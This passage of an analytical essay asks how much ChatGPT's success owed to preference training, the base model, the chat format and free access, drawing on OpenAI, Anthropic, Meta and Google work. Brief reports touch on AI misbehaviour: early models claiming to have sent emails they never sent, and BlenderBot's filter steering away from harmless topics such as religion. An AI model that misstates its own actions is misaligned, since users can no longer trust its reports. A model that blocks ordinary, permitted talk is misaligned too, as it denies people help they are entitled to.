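The same distinction weakens Christiano's evidence, because text-davinci-002, the supervised model in his comparison, was a FeedME model. A small gap between it and text-davinci-003 would suggest that PPO adds little once a model has learned from rated answers, but not that a model could do without ratings. Christiano's claim about good dialogues would be well supported if he meant dialogues in which people had selected or corrected what the model wrote, but Schulman's condition counts against it if he meant dialogues written entirely by people.

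### How small the gap should be

The strong version of this view predicts that a model fine-tuned only on well-written human dialogues would nearly tie with a version of the same model that also had preference training. If people preferred the second model's answers in 55 of 100 comparisons, that would support the prediction, but 75 would count against it. LIMA, a 2023 model that learned to chat from only 1,000 examples, is the best-known attempt to test how well a model can perform with demonstrations alone.

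The cautious version of the argument is only that PPO would add little to supervised fine-tuning that uses people's ratings or edits of the model's answers. This would still hold if one-pass SFT did much worse than PPO, provided that FeedME or several rounds of editing closed most of the gap.

A fair test would also give both methods the same budget. A company that skips the rankings can pay the same contractors to write or correct more dialogues. If it does not, preference training may do better partly because more human work went into it. Christiano claimed that imitation is a good substitute, so the money saved on rankings should go toward improving the supervised model.

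Lambert's current textbook, the RLHF Book, comes close to this view. It describes supervised fine-tuning as the base of a model's ability to follow instructions, while preference training mostly affects style and brings "a smaller bump in capabilities". But style can matter a great deal in a chatbot. People may strongly prefer a model that answers directly and in the right tone over another that knows the same facts and solves the same problems.

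## The case that the base model did most of the work

People who credit the base model argue that pretraining gave ChatGPT its knowledge, fluency and ability to write code, and that fine-tuning mostly made these easy to use. Yao Fu and colleagues made this case in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, in an essay reposted as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023).

Those who credited the base model argued that instruction tuning and RLHF bring out abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. Their main reason was that pretraining used far more data and compute. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 examples for tuning InstructGPT, against 300 billion tokens for pretraining GPT-3. The LIMA paper later called a strong version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis.

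We can infer from the difference in quantity where ChatGPT's knowledge came from, but not where its usefulness came from. A model could not learn chemistry, history and Python from 77,000 examples. But about 30 examples helped stop ChatGPT from claiming to have sent emails, a change users would have noticed at once.

Fu and colleagues also thought, based on benchmark scores, that code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model, was probably better at language tasks than the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It did better than text-davinci-002 when the prompt contained a few solved examples, and worse when it contained none. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes abilities easier to use but weakens them somewhat. However, Fu and colleagues describe code-davinci-002 as the base model in one place and include instruction tuning in its training in another. If OpenAI had already tuned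 it on instructions, its scores would not reflect pretraining alone.

### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-3.5. It said that the model had finished training in early 2022, and its model index described the series as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Schulman told Patel that the model was quite good at both language and code. His team had given the chatbot a web browser, but came to treat browsing as less important because the model already knew so much.

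Fu and colleagues tried to infer some of the missing details.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Basis for the GPT-3.5 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training data | 2019 web pages | 2021 | OpenAI's documentation |
| Code | No separate code collection | Blended with text, proportion unknown | OpenAI's documentation |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Fu and colleagues, for code-davinci-002 |
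| Parameters | 175 billion | Unknown | Fu and colleagues speculated that it might be much larger |
| Amount of training text | 300 billion tokens | Unknown | Fu and colleagues guessed that OpenAI added web pages from 2019 to 2021 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT models learn a separate signal for each position in the window, and they work badly at positions beyond those they trained on. Fu and colleagues therefore thought the longer window and the newer data made it very likely that OpenAI had trained a new base model instead of continuing with GPT-3.

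They were less sure what the code did, but suspected it gave GPT-3.5 its ability to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-3 could not do this, and text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning, did it much less well than the GPT-3.5 models. PaLM, a Google model with some code in its training data, could do it. They acknowledged that these are only correlations. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that he still knew of no public ablation that tested whether code improves reasoning, and that few people can afford to pretrain enough large models to find out.

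OpenAI trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with supervised methods, but the first was built on GPT-3 and the second on GPT-3.5. Fu and colleagues considered text-davinci-001 worse in many respects. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the base model, but OpenAI may also have improved the tuning data, and the essay gives no scores that would show how much the base model contributed.

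### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a more direct test, on ChatGPT's successor. OpenAI gave GPT-4's base model and the version trained with RLHF the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, from the SAT to sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining.

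Scores on individual exams changed more. With RLHF, GPT-4 did 13 points better on AP Chemistry and 13 points worse on AP Microeconomics, two exams that American students take for college credit. Some of the difference is probably chance, since the microeconomics section had only 30 questions and 13 points is four of them. The RLHF model did better on 13 of the 28 exams and worse on 15.

But OpenAI's test suited the base model. OpenAI wrote each prompt like an answer key, with solved problems and explanations before the new problem. A base model needs no fine-tuning to continue such a document by explaining and answering the next problem. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because it had posed them as plain requests, which would probably have favored the RLHF model. People who ask ChatGPT for help don't usually write out solved examples first.

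The exams measure what GPT-4 could do with a carefully written prompt, not how easily an ordinary user could get the same results. RLHF made a large difference on another test in the GPT-4 report, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with RLHF. But RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

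OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Labelers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts, without knowing which model had written it. Both models had been through RLHF, so the stronger base model probably explains much of the difference, but OpenAI had also kept improving its fine-tuning, which may explain some of it.

### RLHF hurt small models and helped large ones

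In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompts contained no solved examples, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models but raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompts did contain examples, the two large models scored about the same with or without RLHF.

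The large models gained from RLHF when the prompt gave them little guidance, but not when examples had already shown them what to do. We would expect this if RLHF makes existing abilities easier to use.

The team found the same pattern in programming. They took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them further with RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained almost no code. Afterwards, the larger models wrote correct programs more often and the smaller ones less often. The conversations could hardly have taught the larger models Python, so RLHF probably made them better at following the instructions.

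Bai and colleagues warned that their human feedback may have suited large models better because they collected it using 52-billion-parameter models. Unlike OpenAI, they did not first fine-tune on demonstrations written by people. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made GPT-3 worse at some academic tasks, even though GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model, so size alone does not prevent such losses.

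These results support the view that pretraining supplies the ability, but they do not show that preference training is unimportant. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that simple interventions to make a model more helpful and honest brought larger benefits as models grew. Learning from ranked answers also often improved faster with model size than imitation did. A stronger base model may therefore let preference training add more.

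### The same tuning on different base models

Researchers can isolate the base model's contribution by fine-tuning several base models on the same data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues did this in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), using a mixture of instructions and answers, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 805 instructions with text-davinci-003's.

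| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 23.5% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 180 billion | 25.9% |
| LLaMA | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 48.6% |
| LLaMA-2 | 6.7 billion | 2 trillion | 57.3% |

The four models are nearly the same size, so the number of parameters cannot explain the differences. Wang and colleagues thought the likely cause was the amount of pretraining text, and possibly its quality. In a narrower test, *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) trained three base models on the same questions about tables, and their scores on one benchmark also varied, from 26.7 to 37.7. The best of them, Phi, had already beaten the others on most general benchmarks before this training.

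Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single base model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on different datasets. Its win rate was 3.2% after training on Flan V2, a collection of academic tasks, and 70.5% after training on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that chatbot users had shared. This 67-point difference was twice the 34-point difference between the best and worst base models.

This is strong evidence against giving the base model most of the credit for how much people like a chatbot's answers. But the size of the gap depends on which datasets the researchers compared, and no company would train a chatbot on Flan V2 alone. GPT-4 also seemed to favor long, varied answers, since the correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in its answers was 0.96. The ShareGPT conversations also included answers from models that had already had preference training,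 so the 70.5% does not measure what human demonstrations alone can do.

The base model mattered more for knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the best tuning data raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 42.3% to 50.6%. The 65-billion-parameter version scored 58.7% without tuning. Fine-tuning it on the standard mixture added only half a point, compared with 13 points for the smallest LLaMA.

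Newer models show a similar trend in mathematics. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on Math-500, a set of hard problems, from 29.0% to 67.2%. Above 70 billion parameters, base models often did as well as the tuned versions. On easier school problems, the base version of Kimi-K2, a large model, scored 97.9% and the tuned version 95.8%.

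However, these scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. A model that is right only one time in five would still solve a problem in 20 attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

This is a good way to find out whether a model has an ability, but a poor measure of a chatbot's usefulness, because users normally see one answer and may not know whether it is right.

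Base models do worse than tuned models on some tests. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the tuned models did at least as well overall as their base models, and on several tasks tuning raised the score from zero. The base models may have had the relevant knowledge, but if so, the test's prompts did not bring it out.

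### A better base model that was not ready

OpenAI already had a better base model than GPT-3.5 when it released ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and that OpenAI had fine-tuned it with the same methods as its instruction-following models. He said the resulting model sometimes gave amazing answers, but it was unreliable, often made things up, occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs" and was clearly not ready for release.

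Three months before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI already had the GPT-4 base model and an established way to fine-tune it, but it did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, after months of further work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good base model needs only light tuning to become a useful assistant. ChatGPT launched with a weaker base model, but OpenAI had also trained it on conversations.

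Post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, also kept improving GPT-4 after its release. In May 2024, Patel observed that the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points higher than the original, and Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training. Elo scores, which come from chess, convert a difference of $d$ points into an expected win rate:

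$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%. On the same scale, the 70.2% preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 corresponds to a lead of about 149 points. The two figures come from different prompts and judges, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that users' gain from later post-training was substantial compared with their gain from a new generation of model.

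Schulman attributed the improvement to many changes, including more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data. The 100 points therefore don't measure the effect of RLHF alone. OpenAI also had another year of experience by then, so it may have been able to improve GPT-4 more than it could have improved GPT-3.5 in 2022.

### Could a small team have done it in 2018?

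In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a coding-tool company, Schulman suggested that scale had been less of an obstacle than people assume. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a profile that excerpts the interview, he thought a few people with full hindsight could probably have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. He cited nanoGPT, one person's small program for training GPT-style models on a single machine.

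In another summary, TeamDay's own interpretation is that knowledge and conviction were missing, not computing power. Neither summary makes clear whether Schulman meant hindsight about pretraining, fine-tuning or both. His remark supports the importance of the base model, though not of sheer scale, if he meant pretraining, but it counts against the base-model view if he meant fine-tuning.

The LLaMA-2 result makes his estimate more plausible, at least for the quality of ordinary answers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. With 6.7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, LLaMA-2 would have needed about 930 petaflop/s-days, a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Yet after fine-tuning, it beat text-davinci-003 in 57.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

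The model did not match GPT-3.5 in other ways. It scored 49.2% on MMLU, while ChatGPT scored 67.9% in the same study. Its tuning data included answers from GPT-4 and other OpenAI models, none of which existed in 2018. A team then would have needed people to write or correct the answers, and hindsight about what good answers look like.

### Why neither has a fixed share

The contributions of the base model and fine-tuning depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3 can handle 50% of users' requests and that a plain prompt gets it to use that ability 40% of the time, so it gives a useful answer to 20% of requests. Suppose also that a better base model raises the 50% to 80%, and that fine-tuning raises the 40% to 90%. Without fine-tuning, the better base model raises the share of useful answers from 20% to 32%. With fine-tuning, it raises the share from 45% to 72%.

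| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Older base model | 20% | 45% |
| Newer base model | 32% | 72% |

Together, the two changes add 52 points. Improving the base model accounts for 12 of those points (23%) if OpenAI does it before fine-tuning, and 27 (52%) if OpenAI does it afterward. The same improvement adds more after fine-tuning because users can then easily use the model's abilities.

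In Wang and colleagues' results, too, a larger model was of little use in open-ended conversation if fine-tuning had taught it to give the short answers of an academic test. When they fine-tuned on Flan V2, moving from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to the 13-billion-parameter version raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 3.2%. With ShareGPT, the same move raised it from 62.4% to 70.5%.

Scale and tuning can also substitute for each other. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Schulman told Patel that developers can get a weaker model to do almost anything with enough data, but may have to put a lot of effort into each skill. He said a stronger model might do the right thing without extra training. For example, models fine-tuned only on English conversations usually behave well in Spanish too.

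The best tuning data also varies from one base model to another. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned five base models on answers written by other models. Answers from larger models did not always give better results than answers from medium-sized ones, and base models tended to learn more from models in their own family. So even if OpenAI had tuned GPT-3 on the data it used for ChatGPT, the result might not have shown how good an assistant GPT-3 could become, because different data might have suited it better.

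## The case for the chat format and free access, tested on earlier chatbots

Christiano doubted that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success and thought three other factors mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users instead of serving developers through an API, and had made it much easier for people to try. Most people also had not noticed how good GPT-3 was or how far language models had come since, so ChatGPT showed them years of progress at once. Christiano thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

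More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its launch, while Facebook took ten months to reach a million users, as Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). Two months after the launch, ChatGPT had 100 million active users, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024).

These figures measure adoption, not usefulness. Free access can bring a mediocre model to 100 million people without improving its answers. The chat format, though, can make the same model more useful, because someone who gets a poor answer can ask again. If, for example, 60% of first answers are good enough and a follow-up question fixes half of the rest, 80% of users get what they wanted.

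### A model that developers already had

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's staff. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), published by MIT Technology Review three months after the launch, Leike said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

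Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on OpenAI's podcast (2025) that the model at launch looked the same as GPT-3.5 on evaluations, and that OpenAI had added an interface and made careful prompting less necessary. Fine-tuning, rather than the interface, made the model easier to prompt.

In March 2023, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying model had mattered less than its usability, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

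The release dates also weaken the claim that only the interface was new. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002, the FeedME model, since March, but text-davinci-003, the PPO model, came out only two days before ChatGPT. So the public had had months to try the base model's abilities, but almost no time to try GPT-3.5 with reinforcement learning.

If the earlier models lacked only a chat page, it is odd that no customer built a successful one. This puzzled Altman too. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalled that OpenAI had kept telling people to build a chat product because he believed people wanted to use these models through dialogue. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

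Cost was probably another obstacle. Altman said each exchange with ChatGPT cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing, Kahn reported. If a million people each sent ten messages at three cents apiece, that would cost $300,000. A startup paying for the API would have needed a lot of money to offer the same thing for free.

By Sam Altman's account, there was early demand for a chatbot, but OpenAI needed a better model to meet it. Many developers used the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing prompts, to talk to GPT-3. They loved doing so even though the model was "terrible at chat", Altman said in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). He explained that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use RLHF to make the model easy to talk to. He also said, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that OpenAI had discussed building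 a chatbot before it launched the API in 2020, but had not thought the model was good enough.

### Beta testers were not very excited

Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested the chatbot before the launch, and that they basically liked it but "no one really raved about it". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the testers were not sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Fedus, a scientist on the project, however, told Heaven that the friends-and-family test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the chatbot.

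The testers had a free chatbot several months before everyone else, yet they were much less enthusiastic than the public would be. They did not have a crowd of other users to learn from. Schulman thought that people showed each other how to use ChatGPT and got ideas from what others had done with it. In the first 24 hours, people asked it to debug code, write a cookie recipe, script an episode of *Seinfeld* and do their homework. Anyone who did not know what to ask a chatbot could copy these ideas. Open access may therefore have made the model more useful to each person as well as available to more people.

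But this was a small group, and they were testing earlier versions of the model. Schulman also suspected that ChatGPT made things up slightly less than earlier models, and that this was just enough for it to catch on. If he was right, some of the enthusiasm was due to better training.

### Conversations as training data

ChatGPT combined a new chat page with new training on conversations, and it is easy to confuse the effects of the two. Fedus told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit", and that the data had a big positive effect. OpenAI could have used the same data to improve a model that it sold only to developers, or put its existing model on a chat page without the new data. Schulman thought the second option would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. OpenAI released neither in November 2022, so we can't compare them with ChatGPT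 to see how much each change contributed.

Schulman's team had arrived at the chat format through WebGPT, an earlier project in which a model answered questions using a web browser. He told Patel that people always want to ask follow-up questions, and that the model should sometimes ask a question itself because the request is ambiguous. A model cannot learn how to handle follow-ups from training data made up of single questions and answers.

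Schulman argued that conversations also gave data labelers a clearer job. A labeler asked to complete the text "The moon landing was" in a helpful way might finish the sentence, write an essay or explain that the landing was real. If a person instead asks a robot assistant when the moon landing was, the labeler knows what a good reply looks like, which makes it easier to write good answers and to rank them.

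Some of ChatGPT's conversational habits came from human raters' rankings. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI wanted the model to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, to identify itself as an AI, and not to claim abilities it lacked. ChatGPT's phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged during training. Leike said OpenAI had not explicitly put it in, but raters ranked it highly.

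Fedus's remark is good evidence that the chat page was not the only important change. But he did not say whether the conversational data helped mainly through the written examples, used for supervised fine-tuning, or through the rankings, used for RLHF.

### Progress that few people had noticed

When OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API in 2020, it drew some attention in Silicon Valley and almost none elsewhere, Altman told Sequoia Capital. The only real businesses he could remember anyone building on it wrote advertising copy. But some researchers who tried GPT-3 were stunned. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he felt he could use it to reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student there, said "it almost was like we had a secret", because everyone he showed it to was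 amazed.

If people were reacting mainly to progress they had missed, those who had followed the field closely should have been the least surprised by ChatGPT. That was true at OpenAI. Altman told Stratechery that the staff had grown used to GPT-4 and that many thought a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 would flop. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley and Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Callison-Burch also said that his experience with GPT-3 had prepared him for ChatGPT.

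But many other experts were shocked. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers had been working on disappeared in a day. People at a major language-processing conference a week after the launch asked whether it would be the last one. Researchers had known about GPT-3 for more than two years, though some had refused to take the claims about scaling seriously. Others may have been reacting to real improvements since GPT-3.

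GPT-3 would have made a much worse impression on the public. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, judged its common-sense knowledge to be about two-thirds good. When Nazneen Rajani, an AI researcher, asked it whether women should be allowed to vote, its answer was no. A chat page in 2020 would have exposed millions of people to answers like this. Better base models and better fine-tuning both contributed to the progress that surprised people in November 2022, so their surprise helps explain the strong reaction, but not which improvement had made the model good.

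Surprise also wears off. At OpenAI's Christmas party, Altman told the staff he expected the excitement to die down. AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence* cites a report by the traffic monitor SimilarWeb that ChatGPT was losing users after a few months. But by 2025, more than 500 million people were using it every week. People evidently found lasting uses for it, though by then OpenAI had replaced the original model with much better ones.

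### The chatbots that came before

ChatGPT was far from the first chatbot built on a large language model. The table compares it with seven others and draws partly on the survey in Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023). A dash marks training details that press reports at the time did not give.

| Chatbot | Base model | SFT | Preference training | Public access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
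| Meena (Google) | About 3 billion parameters, trained on dialogue | No | No | None | Open-ended conversation |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and web text | Yes | Ratings trained a filter and a ranker; no reinforcement learning | Limited version in a test app from August 2022 | Open-ended conversation |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | OPT, 175 billion parameters | Yes | Corrections from crowdworkers; no reinforcement learning | Free page for US adults from August 2022 | Conversation and research |
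| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Yes | RLHF | None | Answers backed by web sources |
| Anthropic's assistant | 52 billion parameters | No human-written demonstrations | RLHF | None | General assistance |
| Galactica (Meta) | A model for science | – | – | Public demo for three days in November 2022 | Scientific writing and mathematics |
| Character.AI | – | – | User feedback, method unknown | Open to anyone | Conversation with characters |
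| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5 | Yes, on dialogues | RLHF with PPO | Free page from 30 November 2022 | General assistance |

No other chatbot in the table is known to have combined RLHF with open access to a general assistant. So their histories can show that some factors were not enough by themselves, but not how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF.

The table also counts against Habryka's claim that rival labs had no RLHF pipeline, since DeepMind had used RLHF for Sparrow. He could still reply that DeepMind, which Irving had joined, was not independent of OpenAI's early work. Because neither Sparrow nor Anthropic's assistant was open to the public, we don't know whether people would have embraced them as they did ChatGPT.

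### BlenderBot 3 had a free chat page

BlenderBot 3 is the most useful comparison. Meta put it on a free web page on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a page much like a text-messaging app, with buttons for liking or disliking each reply. The bot could search the internet and remember facts about the user from earlier in the conversation, such as the color of their cat.

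In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) counted 227,637 conversations that users shared with Meta in the 15 weeks between BlenderBot's launch and 17 November. ChatGPT had more than four times that many users in its first five days. BlenderBot was open only to adults in the United States, and some users chose not to share their conversations. But sharing was the default, so Meta's count is unlikely to have missed most of them.

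Reporters agreed that BlenderBot had failed but disagreed on how. The New York Times (2023) called it "a flop" that received very little notice when it came out, whereas Fortune (2023) described a lot of bad press about its incoherent, offensive and conspiratorial replies. The bot told users that Donald Trump was still president and that Mark Zuckerberg was creepy. Popular Science reported that it produced racist comments and fake news within days of its launch.

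Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave almost the opposite explanation. He said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). If a user mentioned religion, for example, the bot would change the subject. Shuster and colleagues describe a separate classifier that checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either seemed unsafe, the bot said something unrelated. Both complaints can be true, because a filter can block harmless discussions of religion while letting through a false statement about who is president.

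Ordinary mistakes may have done more damage than either offensive replies or the filter. Crowdworkers judged 85.5% of BlenderBot's replies good in conversations that were not hostile. They called only 0.6% inappropriate, but another 5.3% were nonsensical and 5.8% ignored what the user had just said. The bot gave about 12 replies per conversation. If mistakes were spread evenly and independently, the probability that a conversation contained no bad reply would be

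$$0.855^{12} \approx 0.15$$

About five out of six conversations would then contain at least one bad reply, so a chatbot whose replies are decent on average can still annoy most of its users.

Meta later trained an updated version, BlenderBot 3x, on people's conversations with the original and their feedback. It used human judgments to build a reward model, then trained the bot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, without PPO. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. By the same calculation, the share of conversations with no bad reply would rise from 15% to 50%. This suggests that human judgments could have made BlenderBot considerably better, though part of the improvement came from training on new conversations.

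Several other differences could explain why the public preferred ChatGPT. BlenderBot's base model, OPT, had as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on much less text, and GPT-3.5 was better still. Christiano thought that weak base models had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Meta had also fine-tuned BlenderBot mainly for small talk, answering factual questions and tasks such as looking things up, which are quite different from writing a cover letter or a working computer program. The fine-tuning data included conversations about people's personalities and feelings, and dialogue from a medieval fantasy game.

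BlenderBot therefore shows that a free chat page was not enough to make a chatbot popular. But its base model and purpose also differed from ChatGPT's, so the comparison does not show that RLHF made the difference.

### Google kept its chatbots back

Google had powerful chatbots well before ChatGPT, but it never released Meena and released only a limited version of LaMDA to the public. We can infer little about how useful they were from their absence from the market.

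These chatbots had a different purpose from ChatGPT, however. Google judged Meena by whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) point out in *LaMDA* that a bot can score 70% on making sense alone by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". For LaMDA, Google added measures of whether replies were interesting, safe and supported by sources. Schulman told Patel that the examples in Google's papers were mostly fun ones in which the model played a character, and that the chatbots were not practical enough to help him with his code.

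Google also trained LaMDA on human judgments without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with it, and others rated its replies. Google used the ratings to train LaMDA to recognize good and unsafe replies. LaMDA then generated several candidate replies to each message, removed the unsafe ones and showed the best of the rest. Thoppilan and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved every measure, while making the model larger did much less for safety and factual support. Google's research therefore did not suggest that a large base model and a chat format were enough.

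Google's reasons for holding back were partly commercial. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search. But a single answer leaves less room for advertising than a page of links, and Google could be held responsible if the answer was wrong. Some employees also complained that the company kept new technology off the market for fear of bad publicity.

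Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the newspaper that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that releasing models to the public had given OpenAI a real advantage. He said OpenAI had spent two years collecting feedback from people who used its models. This supports the case for both access and preference training. Even if paid contractors rank the answers, public use gives a developer realistic requests to train on, as it did for InstructGPT.

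### Galactica's mistakes mattered more

Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model that could write scientific articles and solve mathematical problems. When someone asked for a paper on the history of bears in space, it made one up. Meta took the demo down after three days because critics said its scientific summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased.

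ChatGPT also made things up, which Schulman told Heaven was the team's biggest concern before the launch. But an invented fact can ruin a scientific article while doing no harm to a limerick or a *Seinfeld* script. People could try ChatGPT on many tasks and keep using it for the ones it did well. OpenAI also called its chatbot a research preview, whereas Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists.

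The companies' reputations probably mattered too. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting, with "fewer sins to pay for" than the large technology companies. The effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of model quality, because a company with a worse reputation might have had to withdraw a chatbot as good as ChatGPT.

### Character.AI found an audience

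Not every earlier chatbot failed. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. Its users could create a chatbot by writing a short description of a real or imaginary person, then talk to it.

Shazeer said that engagement with Character.AI rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper did not report how many people used the service, so we can't compare its early growth with ChatGPT's. But Character.AI had found people who wanted to talk to a chatbot, by offering the kind of playful conversation that Google had mostly not released to the public. This supports the view that the lack of public access had been holding chatbots back.

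Shazeer's account also supports the case for human feedback, though he did not say whether Character.AI used the feedback to train the model, choose between replies or do something else. People who spend longer talking to a chatbot character do not necessarily find it useful for writing a letter or fixing a program. Character.AI showed that a chatbot did not have to be a good general assistant to attract users, which is another reason not to treat ChatGPT's popularity as a measure of its usefulness.

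## How to measure usefulness and divide it among training stages

Popularity is one of at least four things that people mean by usefulness. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. We could measure the model's benchmark accuracy with multiple-choice questions on housing law. We could show people its letter beside another model's, without naming the models, and ask which they prefer. We could find out whether the landlord repaired the boiler, which was the tenant's goal. Or we could check whether the tenant was still using the chatbot six months later.

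A training stage can raise one of these and leave another unchanged. Preference training might make the letter warmer and better organized, so that more people choose it, without teaching the model any more housing law or making the landlord act sooner. In two comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues, benchmark scores and preferences did not change together. Labelers liked GPT-3's answers better after plain PPO, even though its scores on some academic tests had fallen. PPO-ptx recovered much of that loss but hardly changed labelers' preferences.

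Success at the user's own task is probably closest to what most people mean by usefulness. It is also the hardest to measure, because a user may not know the result for weeks and has no reason to report it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) ranks whether people leave "having done what you came for" above clicks and time spent. OpenAI also tracks how often people come back, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

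Return visits are an ambiguous sign of usefulness, though. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task, which suggests they were finding more uses for a good tool. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a monthlong study of 981 people in which OpenAI found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

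### From win rates to points

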